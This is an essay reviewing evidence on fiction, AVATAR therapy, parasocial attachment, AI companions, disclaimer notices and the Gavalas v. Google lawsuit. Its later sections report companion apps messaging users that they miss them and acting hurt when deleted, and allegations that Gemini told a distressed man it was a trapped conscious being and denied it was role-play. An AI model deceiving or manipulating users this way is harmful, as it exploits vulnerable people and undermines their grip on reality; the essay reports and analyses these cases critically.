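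In *Immersive virtual reality-assisted therapy targeting persistent auditory verbal hallucinations*, a Danish team (Smith, Vernal and colleagues, 2025) moved the conversation into immersive virtual reality. They compared this therapy with extra sessions of ordinary care, matched in number and length, among 270 people. After 12 weeks, the severity of hallucinations on the 44-point scale was 2.3 points lower in the virtual reality group than in the ordinary care group (95% interval 0.3 to 4.3), an effect of 0.27 standard deviations.

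All three trials used the same rating scales, so their results are comparable. Negative numbers favour avatar therapy. The confidence intervals are 95% for the 2018 and Danish trials and 96.5% for the 2024 trial.

| Trial and comparison | First follow-up | Later follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| **Distress (0 to 20)** | | |
| 2018, against counselling | −2.34 (−4.26 to −0.42) | −1.77 (−3.81 to 0.28) |
| 2024, brief form against usual care | −1.05 (−2.11 to 0.00) | −0.62 (−1.91 to 0.68) |
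| 2024, extended form against usual care | −1.60 (−3.13 to −0.06) | −1.06 (−2.70 to 0.59) |
| **Frequency of voices (0 to 12)** | | |
| 2018, against counselling | −1.22 (−1.97 to −0.48) | −0.66 (−1.58 to 0.26) |
| 2024, brief form against usual care | −0.50 (−1.01 to 0.02) | −0.65 (−1.33 to 0.03) |
| 2024, extended form against usual care | −0.62 (−1.14 to −0.10) | −0.89 (−1.53 to −0.26) |
| Danish trial, against extra ordinary care | −0.84 (−1.53 to −0.14) | −0.86 (−1.65 to −0.07) |

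The advantage in distress shrank by a quarter to two fifths at the later follow-up. It may not have disappeared, because the intervals are also compatible with a lasting benefit. The advantage in frequency halved in the 2018 trial but held up in the other two.

In *The Impact of AVATAR Therapy on Voice Hearing in Everyday Life*, 200 participants in the 2024 trial answered short questionnaires during their daily lives. People who had received the extended form of the therapy reported less distress from their voices at 16 and 28 weeks, but not hearing them less often. The interviews at 28 weeks showed the reverse. Participants completed only about 40% of the questionnaires, so it is not clear which set of results is more reliable.

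The treatment also has drawbacks. In the 2024 trial, 82% of people completed the brief form but only 58% completed the extended one. Garety and colleagues recorded 58 serious adverse events, 30 of them in the extended group. An independent committee judged that none were related to the therapy, although it could not rule out a link in six cases. Smith and colleagues report six such events that the therapy may have contributed to: five hospital admissions for worsening voices and one episode of self-harm.

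### Rehearsing with an AI character

Garety and colleagues describe plans for AI agents that could speak as the avatar, partly so that patients could practise between sessions. Recent studies of AI role-play have mostly involved people, such as trainee counsellors and managers, who want to practise for real conversations.

*Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025) reports a randomised experiment with more than 90 novice counsellors. All of them practised with a patient played by a language model, and half also received AI feedback on what they had said. Those who got feedback became better at asking questions and reflecting back what the patient had told them. Those who only practised did not improve, and their responses became less empathetic. Role-play evidently changed how the counsellors behaved. However, every counsellor practised and none believed that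 the patient was real, so the experiment can't show how much of a real conversation's effect remains when people know it is fictional.

Other studies report what users think of such tools. Managers in *How Managers Perceive AI-Assisted Conversational Training for Workplace Communication* (2025) found ready-made role-plays sterile and wanted scenarios close to their own difficulties at work. In *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal* (2026), 21 researchers practised interviews on simulated people and often found their answers plausible but unsurprising. A predictable partner may help someone practise an opening sentence but prepare them poorly for an employee who bursts into tears. Neither result shows whether the real conversation goes better afterwards.

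### From the therapy room to a chatbot

This evidence does not show that acting out painful scenes with a chatbot is also good for people, partly because no trial described here isolates the effect of the fictional frame. Isolating it would require the same therapists to treat two groups for the same length of time, one through invented characters and the other by working on the same experiences directly. The AVATAR trials compare a whole treatment package with counselling or ordinary care, and Craig and colleagues acknowledge that a similar therapy without the technology might work as well.

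The other problem is that the fiction comes with safeguards. Craig and colleagues assessed 369 people and enrolled 150, and Garety and colleagues excluded anyone in an acute crisis. The therapist watches the patient, can soften the avatar within seconds, and decides when it should stop insulting the patient and start conceding. Both know roughly how many sessions there will be, and each session leaves time to talk afterwards. Even so, some patients got worse, and the researchers could not always rule out the therapy as a cause.

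Suppose Ruth writes the ogre story with a chatbot at home instead. She has the advantage that she can stop whenever she likes and tell the ogre to give in. But nobody has checked whether she is well enough to start. The chatbot receives only what she types, so it may not detect that she is shaking, and it has no plan for the ogre to lose unless someone has built one in. If fiction does make painful material easier to bear, it will do so here too. She may keep writing for three hours because no single moment is bad enough to make her stop, and then close the laptop in the middle of a scene, still in the servant's role.

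## Attachment to characters and AI companions known to be artificial

Someone who writes a story with a chatbot may return more for one of the characters than for the plot. Radio and television audiences formed similar attachments long before chatbots. In 1956, Donald Horton and Richard Wohl observed that hosts spoke to their audience as if to friends, and that viewers came to feel they knew the hosts. They called this parasocial interaction and described it as an "illusion of face-to-face relationship with the performer" (quoted in Schiappa, Gregg and Hewes, 2005, *The Parasocial Contact Hypothesis*).

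A parasocial relationship is a lasting, one-sided bond with a media figure or a fictional character. For example, a viewer may talk back to a newsreader and miss her when she goes on holiday. AURA Lab's *Parasocial interaction* points out that Horton and Wohl based the idea on watching broadcasters, not on experiments. Many of those broadcasters were real people appearing as themselves, so their viewers imagined only the friendship, whereas a viewer who loves a character in a drama has to imagine the person as well.

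Researchers usually measure these bonds by asking people how much they agree with statements such as "my favorite TV personality is like an old friend". Schiappa and colleagues warn that almost all the standard statements overlap with ordinary measures of liking someone and feeling similar to them, so a high score may only mean that a viewer likes a character a lot.

### Losing a favourite character

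In *Parasocial break-up from favorite television characters* (2004), Jonathan Cohen asked 381 Israeli adults how they would react if their favourite character went off the air. They expected to feel much as people do when a real relationship ends. Those with a stronger bond to the character expected to feel worse, as did people with an anxious-ambivalent attachment style, who want closeness but worry that others will leave them.

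These were predictions, and people are bad at predicting their reactions to fiction. The students who read about the girl with meningitis had expected the fictional label to reduce their sadness far more than it did. Cohen's viewers may instead have overestimated their distress, since people often expect a loss to hurt more than it does. Reactions that are similar in kind can also differ in strength. A viewer might miss a character as she would miss a friend, but for much less time.

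*When good friends say goodbye* (Eyal and Cohen, 2006) studied reactions to an actual ending, the last episode of *Friends*. After it aired, 279 students answered questions about the show, their favourite character and their own loneliness. The strength of their bond with the character was the best predictor of distress, and loneliness also predicted it. People can therefore be upset at losing someone they know to be invented, but the study can't show how much the fictional frame softened the loss, because it had no comparable group who had lost a real friend.

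### Fictional acquaintances and prejudice

Getting to know members of a minority tends to reduce prejudice against the group. Schiappa and colleagues proposed that getting to know them on television has a similar effect, because viewers learn things that don't fit the stereotype, grow fond of particular people, and then revise their view of the group. The effect should be strongest for viewers who know few members of the group in person. In the researchers' earlier survey about the sitcom *Will & Grace*, students who felt closer to the characters were less prejudiced against gay men, but this link was absent among students with three or more gay friends.

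In one of their three later studies, 175 students watched a season of the drama *Six Feet Under* over five weeks and felt more positive towards gay men afterwards, according to KPBS (2015). If all the students watched, as KPBS reports, other events during those weeks could explain part of the change. The other two studies used *Queer Eye for the Straight Guy*, a makeover show with real gay men, and the comedian Eddie Izzard. All three studies linked watching to lower prejudice.

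*Meta-Analysis on Mediated Contact and Prejudice* pools 79 results from 21,857 people. Positive contact through media had a correlation of −0.23 with prejudice. Negative contact had a correlation of 0.31, so an unpleasant character can make prejudice worse. Schiappa and colleagues cite a correlation of −0.21 for contact in general, from more than 700 samples. This is close to the figure for positive media contact, but the two come from different studies with different methods, so they don't establish that contact through a screen has the full effect of meeting someone. Contact through media also includes both real and invented people.

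### Bonds with real and invented figures

Both the fictional *Six Feet Under* and the non-fiction *Queer Eye* seem to have improved viewers' attitudes. This suggests that a fictional character can have some of the same effect as a real media figure, but the programmes differ in too many ways to show whether one has a stronger effect. A fair test would present the same person to some viewers as a character and to others as himself.

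Schiappa and colleagues also cite a review of thirty studies in which people formed stronger bonds with characters who seemed more realistic. "Realistic" here means lifelike, and an invented nurse in a hospital drama can seem more lifelike than a real celebrity who always performs for the camera. The finding suggests that people will become attached to an artificial character that behaves convincingly, but it doesn't show that believing someone exists strengthens the bond.

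Petrova (2026), in *People with unfulfilled romantic needs form stronger attachments to fictional characters*, reports that people who are single or unhappy with their partner have stronger romantic feelings for fictional characters. The characters may be a substitute for a partner, or people who fall for characters may find real partners disappointing.

### What AI companions add

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses as a friend, partner or recurring character, whether or not the company designed it for that. Unlike a television character, it responds to the user, and it may bring up things she said earlier. If she mentions on Monday that she is dreading a hospital appointment, it may ask on Thursday how the appointment went. She can also choose its personality and invent its past. The conversation goes both ways, although the bond is still one-sided if the software has no feelings.

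Companies encourage this attachment. In *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?*, which Scientific American reprinted from Nature, the law researcher Claire Boine recalls that two minutes after she downloaded the companion app Replika, it messaged her that it missed her and offered to send a selfie. Some apps also wait a random time before replying, because unpredictable rewards tend to keep people coming back.

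A relationship with an AI companion can continue indefinitely, whereas a novel ends and AVATAR therapy had a planned number of sessions. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) hypothesise that the lack of an endpoint may harm users by making it hard to leave. They cite users who felt guilty about neglecting or deleting a companion, and companions that described themselves as hurt or afraid when this happened.

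Knox and colleagues compare AI companions with Tamagotchis, the electronic pets of the 1990s. A neglected Tamagotchi died, which upset its young owner, but some well-kept ones grew up, found a partner and left home. An AI companion's story could also end happily, but a company that sells monthly subscriptions has little reason to end it.

### Make-believe or partial belief

Several philosophers argue that people use AI companions much as children use props in make-believe. According to Voinea and colleagues, Mallory (2023) asks whether a chatbot's words mean anything, since most theories of meaning require a speaker to have a mind or some suitable connection to the world. He proposes that the words are literally meaningless but have meaning within the make-believe. A user who reads "I missed you" imagines that someone has missed her, just as a reader imagines that Anna Karenina has spoken.

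Voinea and colleagues use users' own accounts to support the view that a user can be moved without being deluded. A woman called Ayrin, who set up ChatGPT as a boyfriend named Leo, said she didn't believe he was real but his effects on her life were. Another woman compared her chatbot to romance novels. A third user, who talked to a chatbot that imitated a dead man, said he was pretending and that this sounded silly even to him.

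Krueger and Roberts (2024) also defend a make-believe account, and they consider what users imagine a companion is doing while the app is closed. A user may picture a companion named Leo at work, although no text is being generated and nothing is happening to him. Readers similarly assume that a character has slept between two chapters.

On the rival view, many users hold mixed or changing beliefs about what they are talking to. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who knew that the companion was a program but also found it real. The user worried about what would happen to the companion if they could no longer talk to it. They had read that deleting an account erases the companion, and they refused to take that risk. A child who pretends that tree stumps are bears doesn't worry about the bears' welfare after the game. A defender of the make-believe account could say that the user's worry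 is also part of a game, but a person who makes plans in case a companion might suffer seems to believe, at least partly, that it can.

Users' reports cannot settle whether they believe a companion's feelings are real, partly because "I know it isn't real" is the socially acceptable answer. People may also say it sincerely and still feel differently late at night. Probably some users are playing, some half believe, and many move between the two. This affects whether calling the companion fictional weakens attachment. Users who are playing already accept that its feelings are fictional and may be attached to it anyway, so a reminder gives them no new reason to care less. A user who suspects that the companion can suffer might care less if she became convinced that it can't.

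### When a companion closes or changes

The companion app Soulmate closed in 2023 with a few days' notice. Jaime Banks, a communication researcher at Syracuse University, asked users on their forum to take part in a study, and dozens responded. Many described deep grief, and one man said he felt he was losing the love of his life.

Banks told Nature that the people she talked to knew the chatbot was not a person. They said something like "even if it's not real, my feelings about the connection are". This is good evidence that knowing a companion is artificial does not always prevent grief. It cannot show how common the grief is, because people who felt little had less reason to volunteer.

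In 2023, the company behind Replika removed erotic role-play, and many users found their companions suddenly cold. In *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), Julian De Freitas, Noah Castelo and colleagues found that users felt their companion was no longer the same individual. The more they felt this, the more they mourned and the less they valued the new version. In further studies, users said they felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend, and they mourned the loss of a companion more than the loss of other products. However, people usually mourn products little, and none of these studies compared losing a companion with losing that friend.

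Grief for a companion also differs from grief for Anna Karenina. A reader can reopen the novel and find Anna unchanged, but Soulmate's users lost something real, a nightly conversation with a companion that remembered their day. They could know that Anne or Leo was fictional and still be right that those conversations had ended. Knowing that a companion is fictional can therefore remove only part of the reason for grief.

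### What Character.AI users look for

Character.AI lets users create and share characters. For *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) collected the descriptions of about 5.8 million characters and analysed 2,468 of them, taking 1,468 from the most popular and 1,000 at random. They also read 2,078 Reddit posts about the platform.

| Feature of the description | Popular characters | Random sample |
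|---|---|---|
| Intimate relationship with the user | 63% | 51% |
| Imbalance of power | 26% | 16% |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |
| Obsessive or otherwise unhealthy attachment | 18% | 9% |
| Character from an existing film, game or book | 39% | 57% |

About 8% of the popular descriptions involve the mafia or another crime group, and 20% are set in a school or similar place. When a description sets up an imbalance of power, the character often has more power than the user. Kieserman and colleagues conclude that many users want a romantic scene or a story, not a lasting companion. The descriptions resemble popular romance fiction, which fits the make-believe account. However, they show only what creators had in mind at the start, not how the conversations went or whether users who came for a story stayed because the character took an interest in their lives.

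The Reddit posts suggest that some people do become absorbed. Several users shared screenshots showing 19 hours or more on the platform in a day. One person spent almost seven hours a day there hoping to feel less lonely, but felt lonelier. Another doubted that any human partner could compare with the chatbot. The researchers searched for posts about addiction, so these cases can't show how common the problem is, but they do show that it can occur even in an openly fictional setting.

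### Companionship and well-being

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom also shared their chats. Only 11.8% gave companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51% used words like "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe the chatbot they talked to most. More than half of the users who said they came mainly for entertainment described the relationship this way. Evidently, many users don't separate fiction from companionship.

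Zhang and colleagues calculated a well-being score by averaging answers to six questions on topics such as life satisfaction, loneliness and belonging. They measured companionship use in three ways. On each measure, more companionship use was associated with lower well-being among people who used chatbots equally intensively. The brackets give 95% intervals.

| Measure of companionship use | Association with well-being | Extra association when use was more intense |
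|---|---|---|
| Main reason the user gave | −0.48 (−0.70 to −0.25) | −0.31 (−0.56 to −0.06) |
| The user's description of the relationship | −0.32 (−0.47 to −0.17) | 0.01 (−0.14 to 0.16) |
| Share of companionship in the chats | −0.27 (−0.46 to −0.09) | −0.13 (−0.32 to 0.05) |

People who came mainly for companionship were worse off by about as much as single people were compared with those in a relationship (−0.47). The results in the right-hand column are less convincing, because heavy use and telling the chatbot a great deal about oneself each made the association clearly worse only when the researchers relied on the user's main reason, which singled out roughly 130 people.

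Zhang and colleagues measured everything at one time, so their results don't show that companionship with a chatbot makes people unhappy. Unhappy people also have more reason to look for a companion. Those with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to seek companionship from the chatbot and to confide in it. The researchers found no sign that the chatbot made up for this, but they could not observe how the same people would have felt without it. In the survey answers, more intense chatbot use in general went with higher well-being, but that doesn't show that chatbots make people happy either.

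The study also provides little evidence about the effect of the fictional frame. People who used the chatbot for entertainment might be better off because they treated it as fiction, or because they were less lonely when they started. Zhang and colleagues did not report what users believed about their chatbot.

### Randomised trials

Trials can separate the effect of a companion from the traits of people who seek one out. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues assigned people to talk to a companion, talk to another person, or do something else such as watch videos. The companion reduced loneliness about as much as the person did, and more than the videos. People underestimated how much it would help. In another of their studies, talking to a companion reduced loneliness repeatedly over a week. However, feeling less lonely straight after a chat may not make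 someone's life less lonely overall.

Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano tested longer use in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025). They asked 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to a companion chatbot or playing word games. Guingrich told Nature that the early data looked neutral to positive, and self-esteem had gone up. In the full results, the chatbot had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships. With about 90 people per group, a simple comparison could easily miss a difference of less than about 0.4 standard deviations. Ten assigned minutes a day are also very different from the seven hours the Reddit user described.

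The trial also suggests that a chatbot's effects depend on how a person sees it. Guingrich said that people who saw it as a tool asked it questions, and those who saw it as an extension of their own mind used it like a diary. Only those who saw it as a separate agent seemed to become friends with it. People who thought it more humanlike reported a greater influence on their relationships with family and friends. But Guingrich and Graziano did not assign these views, and people who longed more for company tended to see the chatbot as more human, so the longing could explain both the view and the friendship.

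A larger trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned the topics and whether the chatbot used text or a voice. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but somewhat less dependent on the chatbot. The people who used it most were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. This last finding is a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk. Everyone had a chatbot, so the trial can't show what four weeks without one would have done.

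In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2025) ran trials with about 3,500 people, adjusting a chatbot model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. People became most attached to a moderately relationship-seeking version, but a month of use brought no detectable benefit to their psychological or social health. Users also came to see the relationship-seeking versions more as a friend than a tool, and their beliefs about whether AI is conscious shifted. This supports the view that beliefs about companions change with use, and it complicates Guingrich's finding, because seeing a chatbot as a friend may be a result of talking to it as well as a cause of attachment.

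### The same words from a person or a machine

All the companion users in these trials knew they were talking to software. To find out what that knowledge changes, researchers have to give people the same replies and vary only who they think wrote them. The condition in which people believe a person wrote the replies then serves as the real frame.

In *Psychological, Relational, and Emotional Effects of Self-Disclosure After Conversations With a Chatbot* (2018), Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner had 98 people talk online about either their feelings or plain facts. The partner was always a person, but some participants believed it was a chatbot. Talking about feelings helped more than talking about facts, by about the same amount under both labels. Taken at face value, that is a retained effect of about 1. But with roughly 25 people in each of the four groups, the margin of error on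 the difference in benefit between the two labels is about 0.8 standard deviations, so the label could have mattered a good deal.

Larger experiments have found that people respond differently to a message depending on whether they think a human or an AI wrote it. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024), Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak found that replies written by AI made people feel more heard than replies written by humans, but people felt less heard when they learned that a reply came from AI. Matan Rubin and colleagues ran nine studies with 6,282 people for *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025). When people believed a human had written an AI-written reply, they found it more empathetic and supportive and felt better after reading it.

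Knowing that a companion is artificial probably makes a single kind message less comforting. There is much less reason to think it prevents attachment, since Soulmate's users knew and still grieved. Among people who know they are talking to software, those who see it as someone rather than something seem to form the closest bonds, though the bond may also change how they see it. The experiments on labels mostly involved brief exchanges with no shared history. To measure the retained effect for a bond of several months, researchers would have to let some volunteers believe that a machine was a new friend, and then tell them the truth.

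## Disclaimers, reminders and users who lose track of the fiction

Companies that offer AI characters usually place a written notice beside the chat. Character.AI at first told users only that everything its characters said was made up. It later replaced this with more detailed wording, according to *Character.AI has retrained its chatbots to stop chatting up teens*. The newer notice, as recorded by the policy archive ConductAtlas, opens with "This is an A.I. chatbot and not a real person". It then tells users to "treat everything it says as fiction" and asks them not to rely on the chatbot's words as fact or advice.

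### Three messages in one notice

That notice combines several messages, and a user can believe one of them while doubting another.

| Message | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "This is invented" | The events really happened | Whether the medical or legal details in the story are right |
| "AI made this" | A human wrote or filmed it | Whether it is true |
| "You are not talking to a person" | A human is typing the replies | Whether the software has feelings, and whether what it says is true |

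An AI can write an accurate weather report, and a human pen friend can make everything up, so "the writer is an AI" and "the content is fiction" are separate disclaimers, and neither implies the other.

The difference matters most where a character offers something useful. A reporter who visited Character.AI found a chatbot called "Therapist" that described itself as licensed, although a box on the same page stated that it was neither a real person nor a licensed professional. A woman who asks this chatbot about her panic attacks probably knows that no therapist is typing. She needs to know whether the breathing exercise it suggests is any good, and a fiction notice doesn't help her judge that, just as it wouldn't help anyone judge whether the invented doctor's drug dose was right. The Consumer Federation of America's *No license required* (2026) quotes the American Psychological Association's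 more practical warning not to rely on chatbots for psychological treatment.

Marketing can also work against the notice. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, notes that the company promoted its product as "AI that feels alive".

A notice should weaken an effect only if the effect depends on the belief that the notice corrects. The experiments on labels and warnings mostly fit this, though none tested a chatbot's story.

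### Labels that name AI as the author

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans a message that a language model had written in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that the author was an expert AI model, others that it was a human policy expert, and the rest nothing about the author. Everyone rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

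Support rose by 9.74 points on average. It rose 1.04 points less under the AI label than under the human label, with a 95% interval from 2.89 points less to 0.80 points more. If the human label stands in for the real frame and change is measured from each reader's first answer, the AI label kept roughly 90% of the effect. The interval for that share runs from about 72% to 108% if the rise under the human label is held fixed. The AI label made practically no difference compared with no label (0.11 points, with an interval from −1.73 to 1.96).

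About 95% of readers who saw the AI label believed it, so they had not simply ignored it. When Gallegos and colleagues excluded people who doubted the label they had seen, the gap between AI and human authors grew to 1.82 points, just short of statistical significance. This hints at a small penalty for AI authorship, although excluding people after random assignment can make the groups less comparable. Older readers responded about 3 points less well to the AI label.

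The messages that Gallegos and colleagues tested consisted of evidence and reasoning, and the quality of an argument doesn't depend on whether a human wrote it. But if a companion tells a personal story about a landlord who cheated it, a user who knows that the author is AI can conclude that the story is false. Gallegos and colleagues expect labels to matter more for such human-sounding appeals, but they didn't test any.

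Other experiments have given mixed results. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one where people judged identical arguments less persuasive when they thought AI had written them. But people can rate an argument as weak and still change their minds because of it. In another set of experiments, disclosing AI authorship made little difference when the messages matched the reader's personality. If that result holds up, labels may do little to reduce the influence of companions, which adapt to the user over months.

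### Warnings that a video is fake

A deepfake is a realistic AI-made video of someone doing or saying something they never did or said. Viewers who are warned that a video is a deepfake learn both that AI made it and that the event didn't happen. The warning should reduce the video's influence more than a label that identifies only its author would, because a faked confession, for example, is no evidence of guilt.

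For *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) made a one-minute clip in which a local official called John Carter, apparently filmed in secret, admits to taking a bribe. In their second experiment, viewers first read a general reminder that deepfakes exist, a specific warning that this video was one, or nothing. A control group watched a version in which slot machine noise covered the confession. Everyone then rated, from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), whether Carter was guilty and whether the video was a deepfake.

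| Condition | Carter is guilty | Video is fake | Called him guilty because of the video | Retained effect on guilt rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confession inaudible (control) | −0.29 | 0.00 | 10.4% | |
| Deepfake, no warning | 2.14 | 0.27 | 86.5% | 1 (by definition) |
| Deepfake, general reminder | 0.73 | 0.18 | 62.5% | 0.42 |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 0.62 | 1.88 | 47.1% | 0.37 |

The specific warning therefore removed about 63% of the video's influence on the guilt ratings. The published test statistics imply a 95% interval of about 0.1 to 0.6 for the retained effect, so the warning clearly helped but probably did not remove the influence completely. The fiction label on the murder story removed little or none of the story's influence. Only the video gave viewers a reason to suspect Carter, whereas readers of the story were judging psychiatric patients in general.

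Many viewers believed the warning but still relied on the video in their judgments. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who saw the warning and the deepfake said they thought the video was fake, and 54% of those 52 called Carter guilty because of what he said in it. In the third experiment, which used a deepfake of a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat, the figure was 50%.

The general reminder lowered guilt ratings almost as much as the specific warning, although it did not persuade viewers that this video was fake. It may have made them more cautious about video as evidence. The drawback is that the reminder also reduced the influence of a version of the confession with no face swap, from 2.18 to 1.49.

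Clark and Lewandowsky raise a serious objection to their own results, which they call the problem of "nested fiction". John Carter doesn't exist, and participants knew they were judging an invented case. A sensible person would say that Othello is guilty of murder, although nobody died. Some participants may likewise have treated the video as part of a story about a corrupt official and answered according to what the story implied. They might be much more careful about condemning a real neighbour based on a video they knew was fake.

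The results held up in larger samples. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,250 people each, using a fake podcast clip in which a witness accuses a politician of a hit-and-run. In both, viewers who were warned were less convinced of the politician's guilt than viewers who weren't, but more convinced than people who saw no video. In the second experiment, some viewers also heard that the witness had fraud convictions. Together, the warning and this information only roughly halved the video's influence, compared with showing it without a warning and with a respected doctor as the witness.

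Spearing and colleagues suggest that viewers dislike having a gap in their account of an event. If the video is fake, nobody knows who was driving, so viewers keep the only suspect they have. But this politician was also invented, so the nested-fiction objection applies here too. In *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, Petrova (2026) reports an experiment in which manipulated clips lowered support for the targeted candidates even when viewers suspected a fake. Some of that effect may have come from viewers who suspected a fake but still thought the clip could be real.

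### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

Lawmakers have mostly chosen the third message, that the user is not talking to a person. The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo criticised this choice in a February 2026 opinion paper. The University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their argument.

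They point out that people in relationships with chatbots generally know that they are talking to software and become attached anyway, as Soulmate's users did. They add that this knowledge may encourage attachment. People confide in a chatbot partly because they expect software not to judge them or gossip, and confiding in someone tends to make people feel closer. A reminder that no human is listening could therefore prompt a user to reveal more.

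Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also worry that reminders could distress users. Some users take comfort in a companion chatbot but are sad that it isn't human, and a reminder brings that sadness back. For someone who feels that the chatbot is her only support, a reminder may deepen the loneliness that led her to use it. They also warn that in extreme cases a reminder could contribute to suicidal thoughts, though they cite only one death to support this.

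This argument draws on related research, and no experiment has tested it directly. The claim that reminders don't prevent attachment has reasonable support, because many attached users already know they are talking to a machine. The claim that reminders cause harm is more speculative. Experiments on AI labels and empathy offer some indirect support, since people found the same caring message less comforting when they believed a machine had written it. A reminder might therefore make a conversation less comforting without weakening the attachment, which would be a poor result for a lonely user.

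Reminders could still help people who are mistaken about who they are talking to. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo accept that reminders are useful in some contexts, and suspect they do less harm in less emotional conversations. According to Michigan State University (2026), both want researchers to study how reminders affect emotional dependence and which wording works best.

### What New York and California require

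New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to tell users at the start of an interaction that they are not communicating with a human. This opening notice need not appear more than once a day, but operators must repeat it at least every three hours while an interaction continues.

California's law, which took effect in 2026, requires a notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. If the operator knows that the user is a minor, it must also show a reminder, by default at least every three hours, that the chatbot is not human and that the user should take a break.

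Neither rule requires operators to remind users that a story is invented, so a company could comply with both while its chatbot tells a frightened user that government agents are parked outside.

No published evidence seems to support reminding users every three hours rather than at any other interval, or Character.AI's choice to notify them after an hour. Under a three-hour rule, someone who chats for two hours and fifty minutes every evening sees only the opening notice. The Reddit user who spent almost seven hours a day on Character.AI would see two more if she chatted without a break. Whether two is too few depends on what reminders do. If Laestadius and Campos-Castillo are right, the subject of the conversation matters more than how long it has lasted, and a reminder in the middle of a crisis may be worse than none.

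### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that keeps a chatbot's words the same and varies only whether users take them as fiction. Gallegos and colleagues varied the supposed author of a message that wasn't presented as fiction. The experiments on empathy varied whether people thought they were hearing from a human or a machine. Guingrich and Graziano's *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* varied whether people used a companion, but not whether they took it as fiction. We therefore don't know, for any outcome, how much of a chatbot conversation's effect remains when it is framed as fiction.

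Such an experiment is feasible with mild content. Suppose a chatbot tells users in two groups that a certain brand of heater has caught fire in several homes. One group would first agree with the chatbot to write a story about a nervous landlord. The other would believe the chatbot was passing on genuine safety reports. A control group would chat about something else. Researchers would ask how worried people felt, what they believed about the heater, and whether they checked their own heater that night. A week later, they would repeat the questions and then tell everyone the truth.

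Keeping the words the same would take some care, because a chatbot normally reacts to what each user types, and people may type different things in a story than in a factual conversation. The researchers would have to script the chatbot's lines, which would make it less responsive than a real companion. They would also need to ask users whether they accepted the frame, because many people in the picture experiments didn't believe the labels. The same design could test reminders by varying their frequency and wording. For ethical reasons, it would have to leave out the most dangerous content.

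### Gavalas v. Google

On 4 March 2026, Joel Gavalas sued Google and its parent company Alphabet over the death of his son Jonathan, a 36-year-old Florida man who died by suicide in October 2025. He claims negligence and a defective product, and the case depends partly on whether Jonathan knew that he was in a story. No court has established the events he alleges.

*Our Bond Is the Only Thing That's Real* (Chow, 2026) reports that Jonathan Gavalas began using Google's chatbot Gemini in August 2025 for shopping, writing and travel plans. He was going through a difficult divorce, and the conversations became intimate. The complaint alleges that Gemini told him it was a conscious superintelligence and that he had been chosen to free it (ABA Journal, *Google's AI platform incited man’s death by suicide and ‘mass casualty' attempt*). *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old*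 (O'Brien, 2026) adds that he allegedly came to believe Gemini was trapped in a warehouse near Miami's airport. In late September he drove to the area, armed with knives, to intercept a truck that never appeared, and he died a few days later.

A Google spokesperson told TIME that Gavalas's conversations with Gemini were part of a lengthy fantasy role-play. Google's *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* does not mention role-play. It expresses sympathy, says the company is reviewing the claims, and states that Gemini "clarified that it was AI" and referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline many times.

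Mashable reports that, according to the complaint, he had asked Gemini in August whether this was a role-play lifelike enough to make someone doubt that it was only a game. The Miami Herald quotes the alleged reply, in which Gemini repeated his question about role-playing and answered "No." It allegedly also called the question a "classic dissociation response", treating his doubt about the story as a symptom.

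Google and the family could both be partly right. The conversations may read like a spy thriller, and Gemini may have been continuing them as one. But if the quoted exchange is accurate, the user asked whether it was fiction and Gemini said it wasn't. In that case, he didn't have the fictional frame Google describes at the time it mattered. However, the family's lawyers chose the passages in the complaint, and the full conversations may show that he started the fiction himself, or that Gemini described it as fiction at other times.

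The reminders that Google mentions also didn't contradict his alleged belief. He reportedly thought that Gemini was an AI with a mind, in love with him and held captive, so being told that it was an AI gave him no reason to doubt this. He would have needed to hear that there was no captive, no truck and no mission. A single case can't show whether hearing this would have changed the outcome.

Google had not filed an answer by April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC*, and the court had scheduled a first case management conference for 2 June. No later ruling on the allegations seems to have been reported.

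### How a shared frame fails

Readers of novels and users of character apps choose fiction at the start, but a conversation with a general assistant can turn into a story without anyone proposing one. If the complaint is accurate, Gavalas went to the assistant for help with everyday tasks and never agreed to role-play. A user who starts by asking an assistant about travel plans has reason to take its later statements at face value too.

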